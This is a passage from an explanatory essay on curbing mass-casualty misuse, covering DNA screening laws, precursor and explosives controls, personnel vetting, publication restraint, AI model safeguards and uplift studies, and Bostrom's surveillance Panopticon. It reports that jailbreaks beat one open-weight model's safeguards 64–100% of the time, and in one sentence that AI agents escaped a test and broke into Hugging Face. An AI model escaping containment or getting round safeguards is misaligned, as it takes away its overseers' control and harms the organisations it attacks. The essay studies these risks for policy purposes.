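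Screening costs money and delays some orders, and Gammack warns that a supplier who skips it may win the business. This makes voluntary screening fragile, which is why many suppliers want a law. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* by the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the letter's organisers. Free screening software has also lowered the cost to suppliers. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that put the security benefit at about £3.50 for every pound spent, though any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is.

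### Who has to screen

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen orders. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it began requiring researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers who said they followed its rules. President Trump ordered a replacement for those rules in May 2025. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

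The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, describes the new US policy on DNA screening in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. That is far shorter than a typical gene, and Monrad and colleagues no longer consider it enough to screen only gene-length orders. The supplier must also use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will send test orders to see whether the screening works, whereas suppliers previously vouched for their own screening.

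A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to police their own staff. The policy does not cover private companies or individuals without federal money, so they face none of these penalties. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone but do not have to, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also rewrite the policy, and NIST's part depends on funding.

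Only Congress can close that gap. In January, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would make the Secretary of Commerce write screening rules for the whole industry. The House has its own bill. Neither had passed by mid-November, when NTI urged the sponsors to merge them and aim to enact the combined bill early in the next Congress.

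Benchtop synthesizers are harder to control than suppliers. These machines print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so their owners no longer need to order it from anyone. In the terms used above, they replace a chokepoint with home production. Bostrom's remedy was to restrict who could buy such a machine and have a small number of closely monitored providers make DNA as a service. The new American policy is less drastic. It requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use, whereas the 2024 rules covered only the machine's sale.

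Such a lock works only if it is hard to remove and most machines have one. Machines sold without locks will stay in use for years, like the window panes in Bostrom's story. The same limit on scope applies, since buyers without federal funding can choose a different machine. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their 2030 targets, and as far as they could tell, nobody was working on the problem full-time.

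Britain relies on voluntary guidance. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, in force since October 2024, addresses every user and provider in the country, including makers of benchtop machines. Mehta and Hopkins found no enforcement mechanism comparable to the American threat to funding. In August 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported, citing unnamed sources, that ministers were considering amending existing law to require screening.

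The European Union has the most far-reaching plan, a Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025, partly because national rules on screening differ or do not exist. The Act would bind every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the Union, whoever the customer is. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide yearly revenue. Health ministers held only a first debate on the proposal in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

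Rules for screening orders of synthetic nucleic acids are even weaker elsewhere. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* finds no binding global standard, so how closely an order is checked can depend more on where the buyer places it than on how dangerous it is. An international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, but as *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* explains, no country has to adopt it. China has no national screening policy, although some of its largest suppliers belong to the industry consortium.

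Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could achieve much of what a treaty would. The United States buys 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers who want those customers would have to comply. They estimate that this could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. A determined attacker would look for a supplier the rules don't reach. The DNA would then have to cross a border, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) reports that American border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard protocol for identifying it.

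### What happened when governments controlled chemicals

The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body to the European Union, recommended going beyond screening (EESC 2026). It proposed procedures like those for drug precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, with licences for the customers who may receive dangerous sequences. Economists have been able to measure the effects of precursor controls because drug markets produce prices, arrests and hospital records every month, while mass-casualty attacks are too rare for such measurement.

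Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied the largest success of this kind in the United States. In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. The price tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by half, and admissions for treatment by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people arrested fell by 55%.

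The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests took longer but had nearly recovered within eighteen months, as makers found other sources. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in violent or property crime even while the drug was scarce.

A later study by the same two economists and Weinberg (2014) examined state laws restricting sales of cold medicines that contained the precursors. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by about a third, without a detectable change in how much of the drug people used. Small local laboratories closed, and larger producers, many in Mexico, kept supplying the market.

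A control may work better against attackers than against drug makers. A drug market has thousands of sellers who profit by solving one another's supply problems, whereas a lone attacker has no such network and may expose himself by looking for one. Most people who supplied drug makers would presumably refuse to help with mass murder if they knew about it. On the other hand, a drug maker needs fresh precursors every week, but an attacker may need to buy only once. A four-month shortage takes away a third of the drug trade's business for the year but only delays a patient attacker. The 1995 operation also succeeded because two firms had so much of the market. A government can cut off such a concentrated supply only once, and afterwards the supply is more scattered.

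Explosives are the nearest case that involves actual attackers. Since February 2021, EU Regulation 2019/1148 has barred members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations, unless their country offers licences and grants them one. Farmers and other professionals can still buy what their work requires, but sellers must verify that these buyers are professionals and report suspicious purchases. An earlier regulation, which gave countries more freedom to let the public buy such chemicals, was already in force when terrorists used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016.

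The exemption for professionals is hard to avoid or police. Anders Breivik registered a farm business and bought several tonnes of fertiliser through it before he killed eight people with a fertiliser bomb in Oslo in 2011. Norway could not have banned farmers from buying fertiliser, so a better control would have had to distinguish him from a real farmer.

No one knows how many bombings the European rules have prevented. Any one country has few attacks, the number varies a lot from year to year, and police, intelligence services and terrorists were all changing their methods over the same period. A fall in attacks after 2021 would therefore not show that the rules had caused it.

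The United States unintentionally ran a rough test of removing such controls. Its chemical security programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, covered about 3,200 sites that held chemicals a terrorist might steal or release. Inspectors checked their security, and the government compared the names of people with access against its terrorism watchlist. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023, and the inspections and name checks stopped.

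This is weak evidence about how useful the programme was. A site's fences and locks remain when the inspections end, and attacks with stolen industrial chemicals are so rare that several years without one would be likely with or without the programme. The lapse is better evidence of how fragile a control can be. The programme had run for well over a decade with support from much of the industry it regulated, and it ended because legislators did not renew it in time. A control that is needed for as long as people want to attack would have to be renewed on time again and again.

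### Vetting people with access

Locks and licences keep outsiders away from dangerous materials, but Smirnov was authorised to enter the plant he stole from. Governments therefore also vet the people they let in.

In the United States, anyone who works with *select agents*, the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous, needs approval based on an FBI check. Approval lasts three years, and the check covers criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. The law excludes, among others, people with serious criminal convictions, people who use illegal drugs and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. The FBI check can find only people who already have a record. Since a 2012 rule change, laboratories that handle agents on a shorter list, which includes anthrax, must also judge for themselves whether a person is suitable and keep monitoring that person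 after granting access.

Under the Personnel Reliability Program, the American armed forces review the background, health and conduct of candidates for nuclear duties before giving them access, and continue to do so for as long as they hold the job. Supervisors and colleagues must report changes such as heavy drinking or a personal crisis, and a commander can suspend someone on doubt alone. A separate rule requires two qualified people to be present around a weapon, so that neither can act alone. This protects against a person the vetting missed, unless the two are working together.

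The case of Bruce Ivins shows how vetting can fail. Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The FBI concluded that he had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from, and some of his colleagues never believed that he had sent the letters.

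Vetting failed whether or not Ivins was guilty. He had a long history of mental illness, and a psychiatrist-led panel that read his medical records after his death concluded that this history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The Army could have obtained the information if it had followed up. He kept his access until years after the attacks, and early in the investigation he helped the FBI examine the letters.

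Stricter vetting would probably have excluded Ivins, and the rules are stricter now. But nearly everyone with a psychiatric history is harmless, and scientists who expect to lose their jobs if they seek help may hide their illness from the people best placed to notice a problem. The two-person rule avoids this difficulty because it applies to everyone, so nobody has to predict who is dangerous. It is harder to apply in biology than around missiles, though, because researchers often work alone and at odd hours. Theft is also harder to detect, because an inventory can reveal a missing warhead but not a few cells taken from a flask, which can be grown into more.

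Vetting suits the specialist stage because the people who could do harm also need permission to work. Their employers see them every day, and their careers give them a reason to put up with questions. A rich government could vet tens of thousands of biologists, since roughly four million Americans already hold security clearances or are eligible for them. The main limit is that vetting only works on people who want something the vetting body controls, and someone who can work in a rented room with equipment bought online doesn't have to apply to anyone.

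### The same controls at the three stages

At the specialist stage, material controls and vetting together are about as good as any measure can be. A check that wrongly excluded one in a hundred of 500 specialists would harm five careers. The main danger is an insider who is already past these controls. Ivins was a specialist in this sense, and so were most of the people the vetting was meant to guard against. Two-person rules and good records are therefore more useful at this stage than tighter rules for outsiders.

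A chokepoint matters most at the practitioner stage, because tens of thousands of people have the skill and lack only the input. If the input is like plutonium, the control keeps working very well as knowledge spreads, because hardly any new actors become capable. DNA synthesis is a much weaker barrier. If the 2030 targets above were met and every attacker gave up after one refusal, screening would remove 72% of attempts. That would offset about 13 years of growth in the number of capable actors, at 10% a year. Keeping the risk steady as that number rose from 500 to 50,000 would require a control that stopped 99% of attempts.

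Screening could come closer to that figure if it covered private buyers, foreign suppliers and benchtop machines, and if other checks backed it up. Sentinel Bio is therefore starting work on contract research firms, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may prove less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then put their effort elsewhere.

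By the public stage, ordinary people can get whatever the attack requires, so controls on materials have either failed or never had a chokepoint to act on. Vetting is close to useless at this stage, because the same error rate of one in a hundred would wrongly exclude 50,000 of five million people, and an attacker would not need to apply. Controls can still slow attackers down. Righetti estimates that doubling the work halves the number of people who persist. If so, a rule that turned a one-month project into a two-month one would prevent about half of the attacks. That would save many lives in the case of fertiliser bombs, which are already at this stage, but it would achieve little against a weapon that could end civilisation, since one of the remaining attacks would be enough to do so.

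## Controls on dangerous knowledge and on AI models

If an attacker can buy everything an attack requires, the main barrier left is knowing how to use it. Knowledge is harder to control than plutonium, because people keep it when they share it and nobody can confiscate every copy. Controls on knowledge used to apply mainly to what scientists published. Now that AI systems can explain technical work and correct a user's mistakes, companies and governments also have to decide what those systems may help with, and for whom.

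### Keeping a discovery quiet

Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, later asked colleagues not to publish work that could lead to a bomb. He could not explain why without revealing the idea he wanted to keep secret. The physicist in Bostrom's story of an easily made bomb faces the same problem.

Szilard's efforts had mixed results. In 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris heard his reasons and published anyway. By 1940 American physicists were holding back papers on nuclear fission, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that they had stopped publishing on the subject, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Spies had helped, but Bostrom cites an estimate that it would have needed only another year or two without them.

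Secrecy may have worked better against Germany. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite and wrongly concluded that graphite would not work, so they relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy slowed them. If it did, that was because only a handful of people knew the result and all of them kept quiet.

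A government could try to enforce silence, but Bostrom expected this to fail too. If the United States had closed its university physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered what the danger was. Some would have worked it out and told others to show that they knew, and an opponent of the ban might have published the secret to prove the ban useless. Scientists in other countries would have made the discovery anyway.

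Independent discovery is common in biology as well. By 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details, then reversed itself after the scientists revised their papers, and both papers appeared in 2012. Suppressing only one of them would have achieved little, because the other group had much the same result.

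Restraint in publication therefore delays the spread of dangerous knowledge, and the delay is longest when few people are close to the discovery. Restraint is also easier before an experiment than after it, because a laboratory that never does the experiment has no result to withhold.

### What a developer can control

Much of the knowledge that an AI model could give an attacker is already published. The concern is that someone without the training to understand it could use the model to find it, explain it, and help fix problems along the way. Scientists can't prevent this by limiting what they publish, so the controls have to be on the model.

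A model's *weights* are the numbers set during its training, and whoever has them can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights closed runs the model on its own computers, and customers send requests to those computers. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, some add *classifiers*, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block exchanges that look dangerous. Both measures hinder honest researchers, so a developer may offer a less restricted version to users who prove who they are and why they need it.

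Determined users sometimes defeat these safeguards. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that the developer of a closed model can tighten them after release. The developer can also close a user's account and, in serious cases, tell the police. None of this is possible with a copy running on someone else's computer. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that when people can run models on local hardware, developers lose the chance to detect misuse as well as to refuse it.

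A developer therefore cannot take back released weights, which makes testing beforehand more important. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI made the most dangerous version it could, in biology and in hacking, and measured what that version could do. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version did worse than o3, a closed model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level for biology. The test is sensible but covers only the methods and tools available at the time, and people can go on improving an open-weight model for years.

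Outsiders can't easily judge how well safeguards on closed models work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of mid-2025 models, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses. Much of that information is ordinary science, which a good safeguard should let through. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent tests, done for Anthropic, of safeguards against hacking requests. In simulated tests, attempts to get past the safeguards on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attempts failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models, but Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, and later attempts may succeed.

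Wrongly refusing a request to an AI model does little harm compared with mistakes in most security measures. A biologist whose harmless question is refused loses some time, whereas one who fails a background check may lose a job. Developers can therefore accept blocking many harmless requests, though METR expects those refusals to matter more as models become more useful to science. It also warns that classifiers against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that waits for proof of danger before starting work on them will not have them ready in time.

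### How much models help

These controls are worth having only if AI models would otherwise help attackers considerably. Early studies found little sign of that. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the public evidence. In one study, 45 people with varied expertise planned a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. The plans made with a language model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, and also found no significant difference.

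Peppin and colleagues argued that gathering information is only an early step in a biological attack. The attacker still needs materials, a laboratory, practical skill and a way to spread the agent, and no study had linked better information to success at those later steps. They concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk.

Those models are long out of date, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. Several of the reviewers also worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop AI models. But their point about the later steps holds however good the models become, which is why a laboratory trial is more informative than a test on paper.

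*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that doctors use in gene therapy. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so safeguards cannot explain the result.

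The main outcome was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The trial does not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is consistent with AI users being anywhere from a quarter as likely to succeed as the others to two and a half times as likely.

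Other measures suggest that AI may have helped a little. In growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They had not originally planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

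Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts without AI help on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to get the most out of them.

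The two studies are compatible, because getting the right answer does not guarantee a successful experiment. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits Danzig's point about Aum's failure with bacteria, that some skills are learned through practice, since a video can at least show what the work looks like. A smaller pilot at Los Alamos, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also gave people without laboratory experience a genetic engineering task, but was too small to settle the question.

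The laboratory trial's results surprised most specialists and forecasters, and according to METR they led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk. The trial is weaker evidence about the present because its models are more than a year old, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and later users will have had more practice. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

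Forecasters expected even a large effect in the laboratory to raise the risk by a smaller factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked them what they would conclude if a later trial found that AI made success five times as likely. They associated that finding with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

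Trained biologists may also be more important to test than novices. In 2026 Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI help scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can increasingly operate specialised biological design software themselves, which opens the software to people who could not use it before and lets experts try far more designs. No comparable laboratory trial appears to have tested trained biologists or the models released in 2026.

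The evidence is more direct for hacking, since a model can carry out the whole task on a computer. In November 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Cyber model "Critical" for cybersecurity, up from "High" for its predecessor. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These figures come from the company and measure the ability to break into software. Killing many people that way would also require a target such as a power grid or a hospital network, and a way to turn access into lasting damage.

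The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* finds that AI developers, in their reports, and the British and American government institutes that test AI now consider a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack a credible concern. This is a judgement about what could happen. For biology in particular, the public evidence still doesn't show how much the newest models would help someone in a laboratory.

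### How long a closed model stays ahead

Safeguards on a closed model protect against a capability only until an open-weight model has it too. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures how far open-weight models lag in hacking, using an index maintained by the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

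The gap can be shorter on a single test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 about four months later, in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic set both models to attack part of the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 56 of 410 attempts, and GLM-5.3 in 50.

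Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why such gaps are short. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming computer only a couple of years later. A government can learn who is building the most advanced systems by watching a few enormous data centres, but it would have to watch more and more computers each year to stop anyone from getting a model that could help a novice make smallpox.

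Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could guard a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Righetti's estimates for engineered epidemics, described earlier, give a rough idea of how many deaths a delay could prevent. He expected about 2,000 deaths a year without much help from AI and 14,000 in a scenario with it, a difference of 12,000 a year. Suppose a company develops a model with the abilities in that scenario and keeps it closed with perfect safeguards, but an equivalent open-weight model appears six months later. Keeping the first model closed then avoids about 6,000 expected deaths. After that, the additional 12,000 expected deaths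 a year begin, unless something else has changed.

Suppose a new defence would cancel the extra danger but takes two years to build. If the first model had been open from the start, there would be 24,000 extra expected deaths before the defence was ready. With the six-month delay there would be 18,000, and a two-year delay would avoid all of them. If nobody starts building the defence until the open-weight model appears, the six-month delay still avoids 6,000 expected deaths, but another 24,000 follow while the defence is being built.

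The example assumes that the gap in biology is like the gap in hacking, which might not be true, and it relies on Righetti's figures, which are very uncertain. It is mainly useful for showing that the delay and the defence have to be compared.

A constant gap also helps more when capability spreads quickly. If every new ability stays closed for six months, the number of capable actors at any moment is what it would otherwise have been six months earlier. That makes the number about 5% smaller if it grows by 10% a year, and about two thirds smaller if it grows tenfold a year. In both cases, the gap delays the danger by six months but does not prevent it.

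The gap may soon widen. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models before release, and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship model without the weights. A month earlier, China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Chinese companies make many of the most widely used open-weight models, so their restraint could matter as much as any American rule.

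But the gap depends on the least careful developer. If ten companies reach a dangerous capability, and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping its weights closed for a year, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%. Weights can get out through theft as well as deliberate release. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University calls this approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and argues for spreading defences across society instead.

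### Letting defenders go first

Toner calls the period between the first model with a dangerous ability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For hacking, this means helping the operators of power grids and hospitals improve their security. For biology, she suggests better screening of DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment and faster detection of outbreaks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to treat adaptation as a necessary complement to limits on the models.

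Toner argued against plans to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips and locking down weights. She supports some of the same measures as a way to lengthen the buffer before dangerous abilities spread. Keeping the newest models closed lengthens it, as does forecasting a dangerous ability before it arrives. She thought the buffer for help with known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices".

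A *staged release* uses the buffer by giving defenders the model first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, the defenders Anthropic had chosen were using the model to look for flaws in critical software, and Fasano and colleagues put their total at more than 10,000. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Cyber. Its researchers found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and the company offered the model first to a small group of security professionals. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) describes extra identity checks for these users and closer monitoring of their use of the model.

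Finding a software flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use published Firefox fixes to produce an attack before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 in computing. A staged release can therefore leave organisations that update slowly more exposed, while making the software safer for those that update promptly.

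Restricting access also shuts out some defenders. Some security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it had no access to sufficiently capable closed ones, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. A developer that vets defenders too slowly wastes part of the buffer it has created.

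The head start may also have mattered less than Anthropic believed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalled arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open from the start. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have been a faster version of existing trouble. After a run of serious software flaws and break-ins that some people called "Black October", he largely kept this view but was nervous about it. Ding and Anderson report that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

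So far, the spread of these abilities has brought more hacking but no known catastrophe. That fits both Lambert's view and the possibility that the head start worked, since defenders had several months to repair software before GLM-5.3 appeared. We can't observe what an open release in April would have done.

The method will be harder to copy in biology. A company can fix a software flaw within days and send the fix to millions of computers, but no one can update the human immune system that way, and a vaccine factory or national stockpile can take years to build. If the gap between closed and open models in biology is also about half a year, most of the preparation has to begin before the dangerous model exists. Toner accepts that very fast progress could make the buffer too short, and that attacks could then do enormous damage.

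### Knowledge and model controls as capability spreads

Restraint in publication works best at the specialist stage, when a few hundred experts can know one another, agree on what to leave out and notice who is close to the same result. Controls on AI models do less to stop these experts, because they already have most of the knowledge and would easily qualify for verified access. Bruce Ivins would have passed any check for a professional reason to ask about anthrax. A developer's records of what such users ask may be more useful than its refusals. The larger benefit of a closed model at this stage is that it refuses to teach dangerous skills to everyone else, which keeps the number of capable actors from growing.

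At the practitioner stage, publication restraint has mostly failed, because tens of thousands of people know the essentials. Model controls matter most just before and during this stage, because many people with some training lack only a few skills, which a model could supply. Verifying tens of thousands of professionals is feasible, and OpenAI says thousands already take part in its programme for defenders. The burden is also acceptable, since someone who fails the check loses access to one tool. But anyone the developer turns away can wait for an open-weight model. If the number of capable actors would otherwise grow from 500 to 50,000, closed models would have to stop practically every newcomer, for as long as the danger lasts, to hold the risk steady. Even if they stopped 99 of every 100, the number would roughly double, to about 1,000. Evidence from hacking suggests that closed models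 can hold newcomers back for roughly four to seven months.

At the public stage, a model that gives ordinary people the means of mass killing is already on their computers. Refusals, classifiers and identity checks on other models don't restrict this one, and a new law cannot recall the copies. Enforcing a ban would mean inspecting private computers, which is a form of surveillance. Developers can still withhold the next capability, which is worth doing if it is more dangerous. For example, a model that helps people break into software may be public while one that could guide them through making a biological virus is still closed.

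## Surveillance of whole populations

Once ordinary people have the knowledge and materials for an attack, a government can still try to catch attackers while they prepare. If it cannot tell beforehand who they will be, it has to watch everyone.

Bostrom arrived at preventive policing by elimination. Punishment doesn't deter people in the apocalyptic residual who accept death, even if the police are certain to catch them afterwards. Secrecy and bans on materials both fail in his "easy nukes" story of a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. Preventive policing is more general because it doesn't rely on controlling any particular ingredient or recipe. Bostrom thought its success would depend on how long the preparation takes, how much of it is visible, and whether it looks different from legal activities.

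This argument rules out each alternative only as a complete solution. Several partial measures might still be enough together, so a society may have options besides total surveillance.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's example of intensive surveillance is the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, which AI software interprets in real time, classifying the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit.

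People may take off the tag only in places with enough sensors installed, which include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigator needs to see them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers what else a government could do with such a system.

He calculated that watching everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person per year. For 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion a year. He did not estimate what the system would actually cost, but he expected falling prices for cameras, data storage and computing to make it affordable soon, and thought savings on ordinary crime might then exceed the cost.

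The cost would depend heavily on how often the software raised false alarms. If each wearer set off one a month, and an officer took five minutes to review it, the world would need about 4.6 million full-time officers. Paying them $50,000 a year each would take a fifth of the budget. One false alarm per wearer per day would require about 140 million officers, whose pay would be six times the budget.

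Bostrom argued that it could be too late to start building such a system once a specific danger appeared. Building it and winning political support would each take many years, but a warning might come only days or hours ahead. For example, a laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might then explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. Bostrom therefore considered building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused.

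Bostrom admitted that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggested that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic. However, society would bear the risk of misuse as soon as the system existed, and would benefit only if such a weapon arrived. He held that the case for surveillance is roughly as strong as the probability that the world is vulnerable in this way, and he left that probability open.

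### The arithmetic of false alarms

Attackers are so rare that most of the people flagged by even an accurate test would be harmless. The *base rate* is how common something is in the population being tested. A *false positive* is a harmless person or act that a test flags as dangerous.

Suppose 300 people in a country of 300 million are preparing an attack. That is one in a million, the share Bostrom thought plausible for the residual. Software that flags 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would find 297 of the 300. It would also flag about 300,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. If clearing each person took a hundred hours, clearing all of them would occupy nearly 17,000 investigators for a year.

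Bostrom expected that after a few great cities were destroyed, there would be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Arresting everyone this software flagged would mean locking up about a thousand innocent people for every real plotter.

A government could instead treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. Suppose it gave the flagged people a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests made independent mistakes. That would leave 294 plotters and about 300 harmless people, so roughly half of the remaining flags would be right. In practice the mistakes would overlap. For example, both tests may flag a harmless chemist for buying unusual materials and reading about explosives.

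Bostrom also mentioned a version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. In this example, that would take about 300,000 tags instead of 300 million and, at his price, cost some $42 million a year. It would spare most of the population, but the three plotters whom the first test missed would not wear tags.

A test may not be able to catch 99% of plotters, as assumed, and a government would struggle to find out whether it did. To be 95% sure that a test misses fewer than 1% of plotters, testers would have to run it on about 300 known plotters without a miss. No country has records of that many people who prepared a mass-casualty attack of the same kind.

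### When there are more plotters

The next table applies the same software to the same country with different numbers of plotters.

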